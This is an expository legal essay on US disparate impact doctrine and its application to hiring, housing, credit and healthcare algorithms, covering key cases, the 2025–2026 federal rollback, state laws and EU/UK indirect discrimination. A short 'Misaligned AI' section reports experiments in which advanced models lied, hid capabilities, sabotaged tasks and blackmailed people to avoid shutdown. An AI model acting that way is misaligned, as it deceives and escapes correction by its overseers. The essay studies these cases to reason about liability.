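# Disparate impact law and liability for AI harms that no one intended

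## Liability without intent and why optimizing systems raise it

A neutral practice has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, that a discrimination statute covers. Some statutes make such an impact unlawful unless the defendant can justify the practice, and the plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. American courts developed the doctrine in employment cases about diplomas and written tests. Plaintiffs and regulators now apply it to software that ranks job applicants or picks patients for extra care, because such software can produce very different results for different groups without anyone intending it.

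### Griggs v. Duke Power

The founding case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power ran a generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees. Fourteen of them were Black, and thirteen of those brought the case. Until 1965 the company openly restricted Black workers to its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four departments reserved for whites.

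In 1965 the company dropped the racial rule. It already required a high school diploma for most jobs outside Labor, and it now required one for transfers out of Labor too. On July 2, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (the federal statute against employment discrimination) took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new hires. That September it began to let employees without a diploma transfer if they passed two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

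Both requirements excluded a much larger share of Black workers than white workers. The 1960 census showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate matter, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a battery that included the same two tests. Neither pair of figures came from Duke Power's workforce, but nobody seriously disputed the direction or size of the gap.

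Although the timing of the tests looks bad for the company, the court of appeals upheld the requirements because it found that Duke Power had adopted them without any discriminatory purpose and had applied them to white and Black workers alike. Some evidence supported the company, which paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court left the finding on intent in place but still ruled against the company, 8–0.

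Chief Justice Burger reasoned that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices and not simply at motives. He concluded that the absence of discriminatory intent "does not redeem" procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. He also pointed out that Black workers in North Carolina had gone to inferior segregated schools, so a diploma rule carried that disadvantage into the plant and would "freeze" the old order in place.

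Duke Power had never studied whether diplomas or test scores were related to performance at the plant. A vice-president testified that the company simply judged that the requirements would improve the overall quality of the workforce. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well, and over sixteen months non-graduates made up nearly the same share of white promotions as of the white workforce.

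The Court said that Title VII guarantees nobody a job, and it allowed employers to use any test they could show measures "the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract." With a decent study showing this, Duke Power might have kept its tests. *Griggs* therefore created liability for a practice's effects, whatever anyone intended, but not strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes however much care it took.

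### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the Constitution

Disparate treatment, the older and more familiar kind of claim, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and it requires proof of intent or motive. At the Draper plant, confining Black workers to the Labor Department was disparate treatment, while requiring a diploma of everyone was, on the courts' findings, only disparate impact. Title VII now covers the two in separate provisions, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. An employer can defend a neutral practice by showing a business need for it, but no business need excuses intentional discrimination.

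The Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Recruits to the police force in Washington, D.C., had to score at least 40 out of 80 on "Test 21", a federal vocabulary and reading exam. Black applicants failed it at four times the rate of white applicants, and nobody had checked whether scores predicted performance as a police officer. Two rejected applicants challenged the test under the Constitution, because Title VII did not yet cover such government employees when the case began. The court of appeals applied the *Griggs* rule to their claim anyway.

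The Supreme Court reversed. It held that an official act is not unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact"; the plaintiff must also show a discriminatory purpose behind it. Title VII lets judges probe administrators' seemingly reasonable decisions far more closely than the Constitution does, and the justices thought that any extension of so demanding a standard should come from legislatures. The part of the opinion that Open Casebook reproduces still allows a court to infer purpose from all the facts together, including the fact that a law bears more heavily on one race.

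This matters a great deal for claims about software, because plaintiffs will struggle to prove intent. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that the relevant intent might belong to the many people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who selected the data and tuned the system, or the users who applied it in ways nobody foresaw. On the chapter's reading of the constitutional cases, even an employer who sees that a tool favors men and keeps using it has not discriminated on purpose. By contrast, anyone with the records can count the outcomes.

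A plaintiff who wants to rely on those outcomes therefore needs a statute that permits it. The first practical questions for any claim are which statutes do, and who will enforce them while the federal government retreats from the doctrine.

### The three steps of a claim

Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, partly to undo the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Wards Cove*, which had required employers to produce evidence of a business justification but not to prove it. Lawyers call the rule, now at 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k), a burden-shifting framework because the duty to prove things passes back and forth between the parties.

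1. The plaintiff must demonstrate that a "particular employment practice" of the employer has a disparate impact on a group that Title VII protects, which means people who share a race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer manages that, the plaintiff can still win by demonstrating that an alternative practice exists which the employer "refuses to adopt." Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative: another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

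The U.S. Code (2010) defines "demonstrates" as "meets the burdens of production and persuasion". An employer must therefore convince the court that the practice is a business necessity, not just offer a plausible reason, and if the evidence is even, the employer loses that step. An employer can also avoid liability earlier by showing that the practice does not cause the disparity, in which case it doesn't have to justify the practice. Congress did not define what counts as an alternative. It referred courts to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, which in practice sends them back to cases such as *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975).

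Duke Power would have lost at the second step. Census and EEOC figures showed the disparity, and the company's only answer was a vice-president's general impression. A defendant can win despite a worse-looking disparity, as the police department did in *Washington v. Davis*. The fourfold difference in failure rates on Test 21 was enough to require an explanation from the department, but the Supreme Court said the test would also have satisfied standards like those of Title VII because scores were related to success in the department's training program.

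State of mind plays almost no part in this test. It comes closest to mattering in the third step, where the word "refuses" seems to imply that the defendant knew about the alternative.

### How optimization produces a disparity that no one chose

An optimizing system is one that people build or train to score as high as possible on a stated objective. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) divides the design of a screening algorithm into the choice of an outcome to predict, the choice of input variables and the choice of a training procedure, which takes in the choice of data. In a common version of that procedure, a computer searches for the function *f* that makes the average error on past cases as small as possible:

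minimize over *f*:  (1/*n*) Σ *L*( *f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ )

Here *y*ᵢ is the recorded outcome of past case *i*, *x*ᵢ is the information about that case which the system may use, *L* is the penalty for a wrong prediction and *n* is the number of cases. The formula does not include the gap in results between groups. If two functions have the same average error, the formula scores them equally, even if one rejects far more women. A disparity can come from anything the formula treats as fixed: what *y* records, which cases make up the sample, and what *x* contains.

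*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Barocas and Selbst, is the classic account of this for lawyers. Their earlier summary of it for the EEOC, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), explains that this kind of discrimination nearly always arises from the way data mining works, without any programmer deciding on it.

An employer who wants a computer to identify "good" employees has to give it a measurable definition of good as its target. Reasonable people could choose different definitions, each with different effects on protected groups. The best-known example of a poorly chosen target is a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.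 The algorithm predicted the cost of care rather than illness, and because Black patients had worse access to care, less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. Spending was therefore a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this gap between the thing measured and the thing wanted "target-construct mismatch" and list it among the recurring shortcomings of predictive tools. It can be fixed in some cases. According to Chicago Booth, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, and a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

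Training data can do the same damage even when the target is sensible. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* recounts that in 2015 Amazon discovered that a résumé screener it had built but not used was penalizing résumés from women. Barocas and Selbst explain that training treats past decisions as correct examples, so if an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges, a system trained on those decisions will turn them down too. Data can also mislead when it includes too few people from a group. If only a few older people have held a job, and they had unusual credentials, the system will learn to value the credentials of the younger majority.

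Proxies are harder to deal with because the data may be perfectly accurate. Barocas and Selbst give the example of Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because of residential segregation, that distance can also predict race fairly well, so Evolv removed it from the model, but other companies kept using it.

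Removing race itself from the inputs does not solve this. *On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018) states the condition: a disparity can arise from ordinary error minimization whenever the protected trait is useful for prediction and the other variables allow a rough guess at it. The reason is visible in a standard identity. If the penalty *L* is squared error, the best possible prediction from the information *x* is the average outcome among people with that *x*, and that average breaks down by group:

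E[*Y* | *x*] = Σₐ P(*a* | *x*) · E[*Y* | *x*, *a*]

The term P(*a* | *x*) is the probability that a person with information *x* belongs to group *a*. So the best prediction weights each group's average by how likely the person is to belong to that group, even though the system's data has no column for group membership.

Suppose, for example, that members of group A stay in a job for 10 months on average and members of group B for 20, wherever they live. An employer has 100 applicants from a northern postcode, 80% of them in group A, and 100 from a southern postcode, 20% of them in group A. A system that uses only postcodes will predict 12 months for every northerner and 18 for every southerner. If the employer interviews only people with a prediction above 15 months, it rejects 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The rejected members of group B are the 20 who live in the north, and they would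 have stayed as long on average as those in the south.

Barocas and Selbst sort these problems into models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". Bad examples and skewed samples make a model worse at its job than it appears. Existing doctrine can in principle deal with that, since a faulty model is hard to justify. A proxy that predicts well is harder to challenge because it reflects a real and uneven distribution of the trait the employer wants. The better the model predicts, the easier it is to defend. This is probably the most serious doubt about applying *Griggs* to optimizing systems. Duke Power lost because it had never checked whether its tests predicted anything, but a firm that trains a model on outcomes can cite the model's predictions in its defense from the start.

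People may have been able to avoid a disparity that no one chose. They picked cost as the target and decided what to do about commuting distance. Barocas and Selbst argue that designers can account for a predicted disparate impact when they define the problem, and that they must do so then to avoid it at all. They grant that an employer could deliberately look for obscure proxies to hide prejudice, but they considered this the lesser worry because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from the extra effort.

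### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users wanted. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes cases researchers have documented of advanced models lying, hiding their capabilities, sabotaging tasks and, in simulated scenarios, blackmailing people. Many of the most worrying examples come from controlled experiments in which researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then introduce a conflicting instruction or a threat of shutdown.

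The hospital algorithm is a simpler version of these systems. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted which patients would cost the most. It met its stated objective, and the harm to Black patients was a by-product that no test of how well it predicted costs would have revealed. AI safety researchers treat this as a general problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists defining a system's purpose and checking that the system runs as specified under separate headings, and a developer can do the checking flawlessly after getting the purpose wrong.

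Misalignment differs from disparate impact in several ways. Some systems learn an objective in training that nobody specified, and so fail to meet even the stated one. Blackmail to prevent a shutdown also looks more like a means to an end than a by-product. That may suggest the system has its own intent, but this may not matter much for liability, because courts hold people and companies responsible, and no person or company intended the blackmail, just as the hospitals didn't intend to pass over sick Black patients. A bigger difference is that a disparate impact claim depends on comparing one group with another, and there is no second group to compare if a misaligned system harms a single person or everybody equally.

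*Griggs* placed the burden of justifying a practice on the party that chose it, regardless of intent. For such a rule to work when an optimizing system produces an outcome no one intended, a court must be able to identify the practice at issue and decide whether the developer or the deployer is responsible for it. The parties must also be able to measure the harm, test the justification, find a better alternative and correct the system without breaking another rule. If these steps work for hiring software, they might also work for harm from misaligned AI in general, or negligence, product liability or strict liability might work better.

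## Where a claim without intent can be brought

To challenge a system for its effects, a person needs a law that imposes liability for effects without proof of intent, and the right to sue under that law. In the United States, both depend on the setting. Similar software might reject a job applicant and a prospective tenant, and leave a sick patient off a list for extra care. Federal law lets the applicant and the tenant sue over the software's racial effects, but Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers hospitals that take federal money, does not give the patient that right.

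The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Are effects enough? | Who can enforce that rule |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | Yes, under the statute's own text | Workers and applicants; the EEOC has the power but has stopped using it |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes, but the employer has an easier defense | Workers aged 40 and over; courts disagree about applicants |
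| Fair Housing Act | Yes, the Supreme Court held in 2015 | Anyone the practice injures; federal agencies have pulled back |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed | Borrowers, if a court accepts the theory |
| Title VI (recipients of federal money) | Only under agency regulations, which several agencies have repealed | Agencies that still have such regulations; no private plaintiffs |
| California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York employment laws | Yes | Workers, applicants and state agencies |
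| Texas AI statute | No, it requires intent | The state attorney general |
| EU directives and the UK Equality Act | Yes, unless the practice is proportionate | Individuals in courts and tribunals; equality bodies |

### Employment

Title VII provides the strongest basis for a claim because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the practice, or 300 days in states that have their own agency. The EEOC can investigate, but it cannot block a lawsuit. If it drops the charge, or 180 days pass without a result, the worker can obtain a notice of the right to sue and then has 90 days to do so.

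Nothing in the text limits this to written tests. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that a device for screening applicants, whether a paper exam or a program that scores résumés, has to measure what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that until Congress passes laws on AI, traditional civil rights law is one of the few tools available when automated systems violate workers' rights.

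Age claims come under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. The U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that effects can be enough under this law too. Jackson, Mississippi, had given its police officers raises that were proportionately larger for those with less than five years of service. Most officers over 40 had served longer than that, and a group of them sued. The Court allowed such claims because the key passage of the age statute is almost word for word the same as the passage of Title VII it had applied in *Griggs*.

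The officers still lost. The age statute lets an employer rely on "reasonable factors other than age", and the city had wanted to bring junior salaries up to those of nearby police forces. The Court found this reasonable and did not require the city to show that it had no better way of doing it. The Court also noted that Congress had amended only Title VII in 1991, so the older and narrower *Wards Cove* approach still governed age claims. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), it put the burden of proving a reasonable factor on the employer. Even so, an employer whose software disadvantages older workers has an easier defense than one whose software disadvantages women.

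Applicants face a further problem with age claims. The passage the Court relied on in *Smith* refers to a person's "status as an employee", and two federal appeals courts have ruled that it does not protect applicants. In one of the cases, *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job open only to people with no more than seven years' experience, and the court ruled that he could not sue over the limit's effect on older applicants. A federal trial court in California has disagreed. The split matters for hiring software because most of the people it rejects are applicants rather than existing employees.

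### Housing

The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. Its text doesn't mention disparate impact, and the U.S. Supreme Court didn't rule that it allows disparate impact claims until 2015, when it decided *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* by five votes to four. A Dallas nonprofit had sued over how Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The nonprofit argued that this kept the city segregated.

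Justice Kennedy's majority opinion allowed the claim in principle. The Act makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. Kennedy read "otherwise make unavailable" as referring to consequences. He also noted that nine appeals courts had already accepted such claims when Congress amended the Act in 1988, and that Congress left their rulings in place.

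The opinion included what *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, calls "safeguards" against abusive cases. The plaintiff must show that a policy of the defendant caused the statistical gap, not just that the gap exists. The defendant must also have room to explain the interest the policy serves. These safeguards are demanding. When the Texas case went back to the trial court, the nonprofit lost because it had not proved that a specific policy caused the gap.

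People harmed by a housing practice have two years to sue, and they don't have to complain to an agency first, as workers do under Title VII.

### Credit

Of these statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the least settled on whether a claim requires intent. It prohibits discrimination against any applicant for credit, but it has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable" that clearly refers to consequences. The Supreme Court has never decided whether discriminatory effects alone are enough. Supporters of disparate impact claims under the Act cite congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed the approach of *Griggs*. For decades they could also cite Regulation B, the federal rule implementing the Act, which recognized an "effects test".

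In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed that test and added a statement that the Act does not recognize disparate impact. The bureau had never taken this position in the law's nearly fifty-year history, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

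Borrowers can still sue under the Act, and another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Judges don't have to, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. But a plaintiff who convinces a court that the bureau is wrong may still lose, because the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could try to use this defense for any decision it made after the new rule took effect on July 21.

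The available claims therefore depend on the type of loan. A mortgage finances a home, so a mortgage applicant can also use the Fair Housing Act. Someone denied a credit card or car loan by an algorithm has only the disputed credit statute and state law.

### Federal funding

Title VI prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money, which includes most hospitals, schools and transport agencies. The leading case is *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama had started giving its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued, arguing that this harmed people born abroad. She relied on a Justice Department regulation that prohibited recipients of federal money from using methods with a discriminatory effect.

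The Supreme Court ruled against her, 5–4. It held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce regulations that go further. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. After *Sandoval*, only federal agencies could act on disparate impact under Title VI, for example by threatening to withdraw funding. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) gives this split between private and public enforcement as a reason to repeal the regulations, since the same rule would then apply to everyone.

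For example, Black patients could never have sued under Title VI over the effects of the hospital algorithm that ranked patients by cost. Until July 2026, however, they could have complained to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had its own regulation on discriminatory effects.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations so far as they impose liability for disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, later quoted this instruction in a policy statement. Trump also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact. The order also claims that the doctrine stops employers from using genuine tests of ability because they fear being sued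 over the results. Title VII does allow tests that are job-related and necessary, so the strength of this criticism depends on how hard that is to prove.

The EEOC reacted in September 2025 by telling its offices to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. Changes to the regulations followed:

- On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. Other agencies had used the same or similar wording in theirs, so this became the model for later repeals.
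- On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its regulation on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act.
- On April 22 the CFPB published its credit rule.
- In June the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding its effects provisions, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
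- On July 24 HHS removed its Title VI effects provisions. It did so without asking for public comment, and the change took effect at once, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).
- On July 31 a rule of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, took effect. With it OPM (2026) dropped the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. The agency took comments for 60 days before deciding whether to keep the rule.
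- In August the FTC voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate impact claims. It had brought them under both the credit statute and its general power over unfair practices, and it now considers that it never had the authority. It will continue to bring claims of intentional discrimination in lending. The FTC also agreed to relax some obligations that it had imposed on the car dealers Napleton and Passport Auto Group in earlier cases.

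In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

HUD has not finished repealing its disparate impact regulation. In August 2026 it published a supplemental proposal, which would also remove disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, and reopened the comment period for 60 days. No final rule appears to have followed. HUD adopted the regulation in 2013 and replaced it in 2020 with a version that was harder on plaintiffs, but a federal court quickly blocked the new version and the Biden administration restored the old one in 2023. If the repeal goes ahead, courts will decide housing claims under *Inclusive Communities* without an official test. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) warns that this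 may narrow one of the few routes left to people at risk of losing stable housing.

The CFPB's credit rule is final and in force, but on October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged it in federal court in Massachusetts. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' objections, which also cover the bureau's new limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

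### The Uniform Guidelines

The most important pending change for hiring software is the EEOC's plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines explain how an employer can validate a test by producing evidence that it measures or predicts what the job requires. They also contain the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb for when a disparity is large enough to matter. In an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Justice Department declared the guidelines unconstitutional.

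The EEOC has split the withdrawal in two. It wants to rescind the interpretive part directly by a final rule, which its published agenda scheduled for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. It then sent that rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule appears to have come out by early December. The second part is only a proposal, which must go through public comment, to end the duty to keep records that allow an analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity.

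National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains why employers may gain little from the withdrawal of the guidelines. The plaintiff's claim and the employer's defense are both in the statute, so withdrawing the guidelines removes neither, but employers lose an officially approved way to prove their defense. Courts may keep applying the guidelines' principles out of habit, and an employer that throws away its validation records could later need them. Ironically, one of the EEOC's reasons for withdrawing a separate set of guidelines, on national origin, is that they conflict with the burden of proof Congress set for disparate impact claims in 1991.

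Plaintiffs have more reason to worry about the records, because a right to sue over effects is much less useful if nobody has counted them. The EEOC also plans to abolish the EEO-1, an annual form on which private employers with at least 100 workers report their staff by job category, sex, race and national origin. It cites the form's cost to employers, about $273 million a year.

### Why private suits survive

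An executive order can change what federal agencies do, but not a statute. Title VII's disparate impact rule therefore remains in force, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, as National Law Review points out. Only Congress can repeal the rule, although the Supreme Court could hold it unconstitutional.

The other laws are less secure. Under the age and housing statutes, the right to sue without proving intent rests on the Supreme Court's reading of the text. Agencies can't undo that either, but the Court could, and its housing decision, *Inclusive Communities*, was 5–4. Title VI is the least secure because its disparate impact rule existed only in regulations, and an agency that repeals its regulation ends disparate impact liability for the programs it funds.

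Private suits can only partly replace public enforcement. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court, while a rejected applicant often doesn't know that software made the decision or how it treated other applicants. A plaintiff who wins under Title VII on disparate impact alone can get back pay and an order to change the practice, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination. Lawyers will therefore probably take such a case only if it covers many people.

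### State law

States can fill some of this gap with their own laws and agencies. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026), written for a fair housing group.

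Several large states have recently strengthened their rules. In December 2025, New York wrote disparate impact into the employment provisions of its Human Rights Law, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact regulations that also cover automated tools. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, and they make evidence of bias testing, or its absence, relevant to a claim or a defense.

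Illinois law addresses AI most explicitly. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that "has the effect" of discriminating in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. An employer using the system described earlier, which sorted applicants by northern and southern postcodes, could therefore violate both provisions.

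Texas chose the opposite rule. Its AI statute, also in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the statute. But Texas's older employment discrimination law still allows disparate impact claims, so an employer there that uses a biased hiring tool can still face a private suit.

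Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers (those who build AI systems and those who use them) to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact. This duty was closer to negligence than to disparate impact, since a company that had been careful could defend itself even if the disparity remained. The legislature postponed the law, and President Trump singled it out for criticism in a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. In May 2026, before the duty of care had taken effect, Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189, which requires disclosures instead. A person in Colorado who wants to challenge a system's effects has to rely on general discrimination law.

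A company that operates nationally can't easily use a different model in each state. National Law Review therefore advises employers to expect the strictest state law, rather than federal law, to set the standard they have to meet.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". Under the EU's equality directives, it occurs when an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" would put people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 is very similar, and requires the defendant to show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

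The Court of Justice of the European Union developed this proportionality test in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a German department store that excluded part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The store had to show that the exclusion met a real business need and was both suitable and necessary for meeting it. A practice fails the test if another would serve the aim equally well with less harm. In Europe the defendant has to justify not using such an alternative, whereas in the United States the plaintiff has to prove at the third step that one exists.

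This could make a large difference with optimizing systems, because the defendant usually has the model and the data. In the hospital case, a less biased target than cost was available, so a European hospital that kept ranking patients by cost alone would have to explain why it needed to. The hospital could face such a claim because the EU's directive on racial equality covers healthcare as well as work, education and housing.

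European claimants also have an advantage when nobody understands how a system produces its results. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), British civil servants had to pass a test to be eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates and candidates over 35 passed at less than half the rate of the others, and no one could explain why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap, only to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered the same disadvantage themselves. The employer then had to justify the test. An applicant facing an opaque scoring model is in much the same position.

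In some cases the claimant need not belong to the disadvantaged group. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district to prevent tampering, but at eye level elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could not read her meter either. The Court of Justice allowed her to complain of discrimination against the Roma because she had suffered from the same measure.

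In Britain, intent can affect the remedy. An employment tribunal can award compensation for indirect discrimination that the employer did not intend, but the tribunal must first consider a declaration or a recommendation. Most claims come from individuals, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission can also investigate and support cases. EU countries must have equality bodies that help victims pursue complaints.

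## Identifying the practice and the responsible party

Title VII requires a plaintiff to identify a "particular employment practice" and show that it caused the disparity. Showing that a company employs few women is not enough, because the cause could lie outside the company, such as in who applied. If software screens the applicants, the plaintiff must also work out whose practice it is, since one company usually builds the program and another uses it.

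### Naming a practice and showing what it caused

A supervisor's judgment is harder to identify as an employment practice than Duke Power's diploma rule was, and before 1988 some courts refused to apply *Griggs* to such judgments. The U.S. Supreme Court changed that in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Texas, applied four times for a promotion. The bank had no formal criteria and left the choice to supervisors, all of them white, who turned her down every time. The Court held that subjective judgment can be an employment practice too, because otherwise an employer could escape *Griggs* just by adding an interview to a test.

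The justices disagreed about how precisely a plaintiff has to identify the practice. Four of them, led by Justice O'Connor, wanted plaintiffs to isolate the specific practices responsible for a disparity. Justice Blackmun replied that this requirement must not protect an employer whose process is so poorly defined that nobody can connect any one criterion with the disparity.

A majority of the Court adopted O'Connor's view a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At salmon canneries in Alaska, nonwhite workers did most of the unskilled work on the canning lines, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs. The nonwhite workers blamed a combination of practices, including nepotism and a preference for rehiring former employees. The Court held that the racial difference between the two kinds of job was not enough to prove disparate impact, and that the workers had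 to show which practice caused which disparity.

Congress reversed only part of this decision in 1991. It put the burden of proving business necessity back on the employer, but it kept the rule that the plaintiff must show that each challenged practice causes a disparity. As an exception, it let courts treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff can demonstrate that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis".

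*Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011) shows how hard the rule can be to meet when many people make the decisions. About 1.5 million women tried to sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotions, which the company left largely to local managers. The Court followed *Watson* in accepting that such discretion can be a practice. But it found that the women had not identified any common way in which thousands of managers used it, so they could not sue as a class. The ruling was about class actions and left each woman free to bring her own claim, though few people can afford to bring a disparate impact claim alone.

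Housing plaintiffs must also prove causation, which the Dallas nonprofit in *Inclusive Communities* failed to do. The Court in that case called this a "robust causality requirement", meant to protect defendants from liability for racial disparities they did not create.

### Whether algorithms fit the rule better than people do

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that algorithms suit disparate impact law better than human decision-makers do, because algorithms are consistent, replicable and "flat". They describe the opposite view, that civil rights law cannot keep up with algorithms, as a near-consensus among legal scholars.

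"Consistent" here means that an algorithm applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to everyone, while a manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on mood, fatigue or the order in which they arrive. "Replicable" means that an investigator can run the algorithm again on the same applicants, or change one input and see what happens. "Flat" means that the system is a single process with one set of inputs and one set of weights, whereas a manager's decision mixes explicit criteria with bias, office culture and emotion, which no one can separate afterwards.

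If this is right, an algorithm is the kind of single practice that the women in *Dukes* could not identify. The Supreme Court gave the argument some support in that case when it said that a biased test would clearly have united all the applicants who took it. Kim and Eisler also have a good reply to the complaint that nobody can see inside a neural network. They point out that nobody can see inside a manager's head either, and that *Griggs* lets a plaintiff prove a disparity from outcomes alone.

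Pauline Kim, another law professor, had argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that the doctrine is "a poor fit" for hiring algorithms because its elements do not apply neatly to them. Much of her argument concerns the employer's defense, since an employer whose model was built by searching for correlations with job performance can nearly always show one. That defense comes at a later step of the claim, so both sides could be right that an algorithm might be easy to identify as a practice but hard to prove unlawful.

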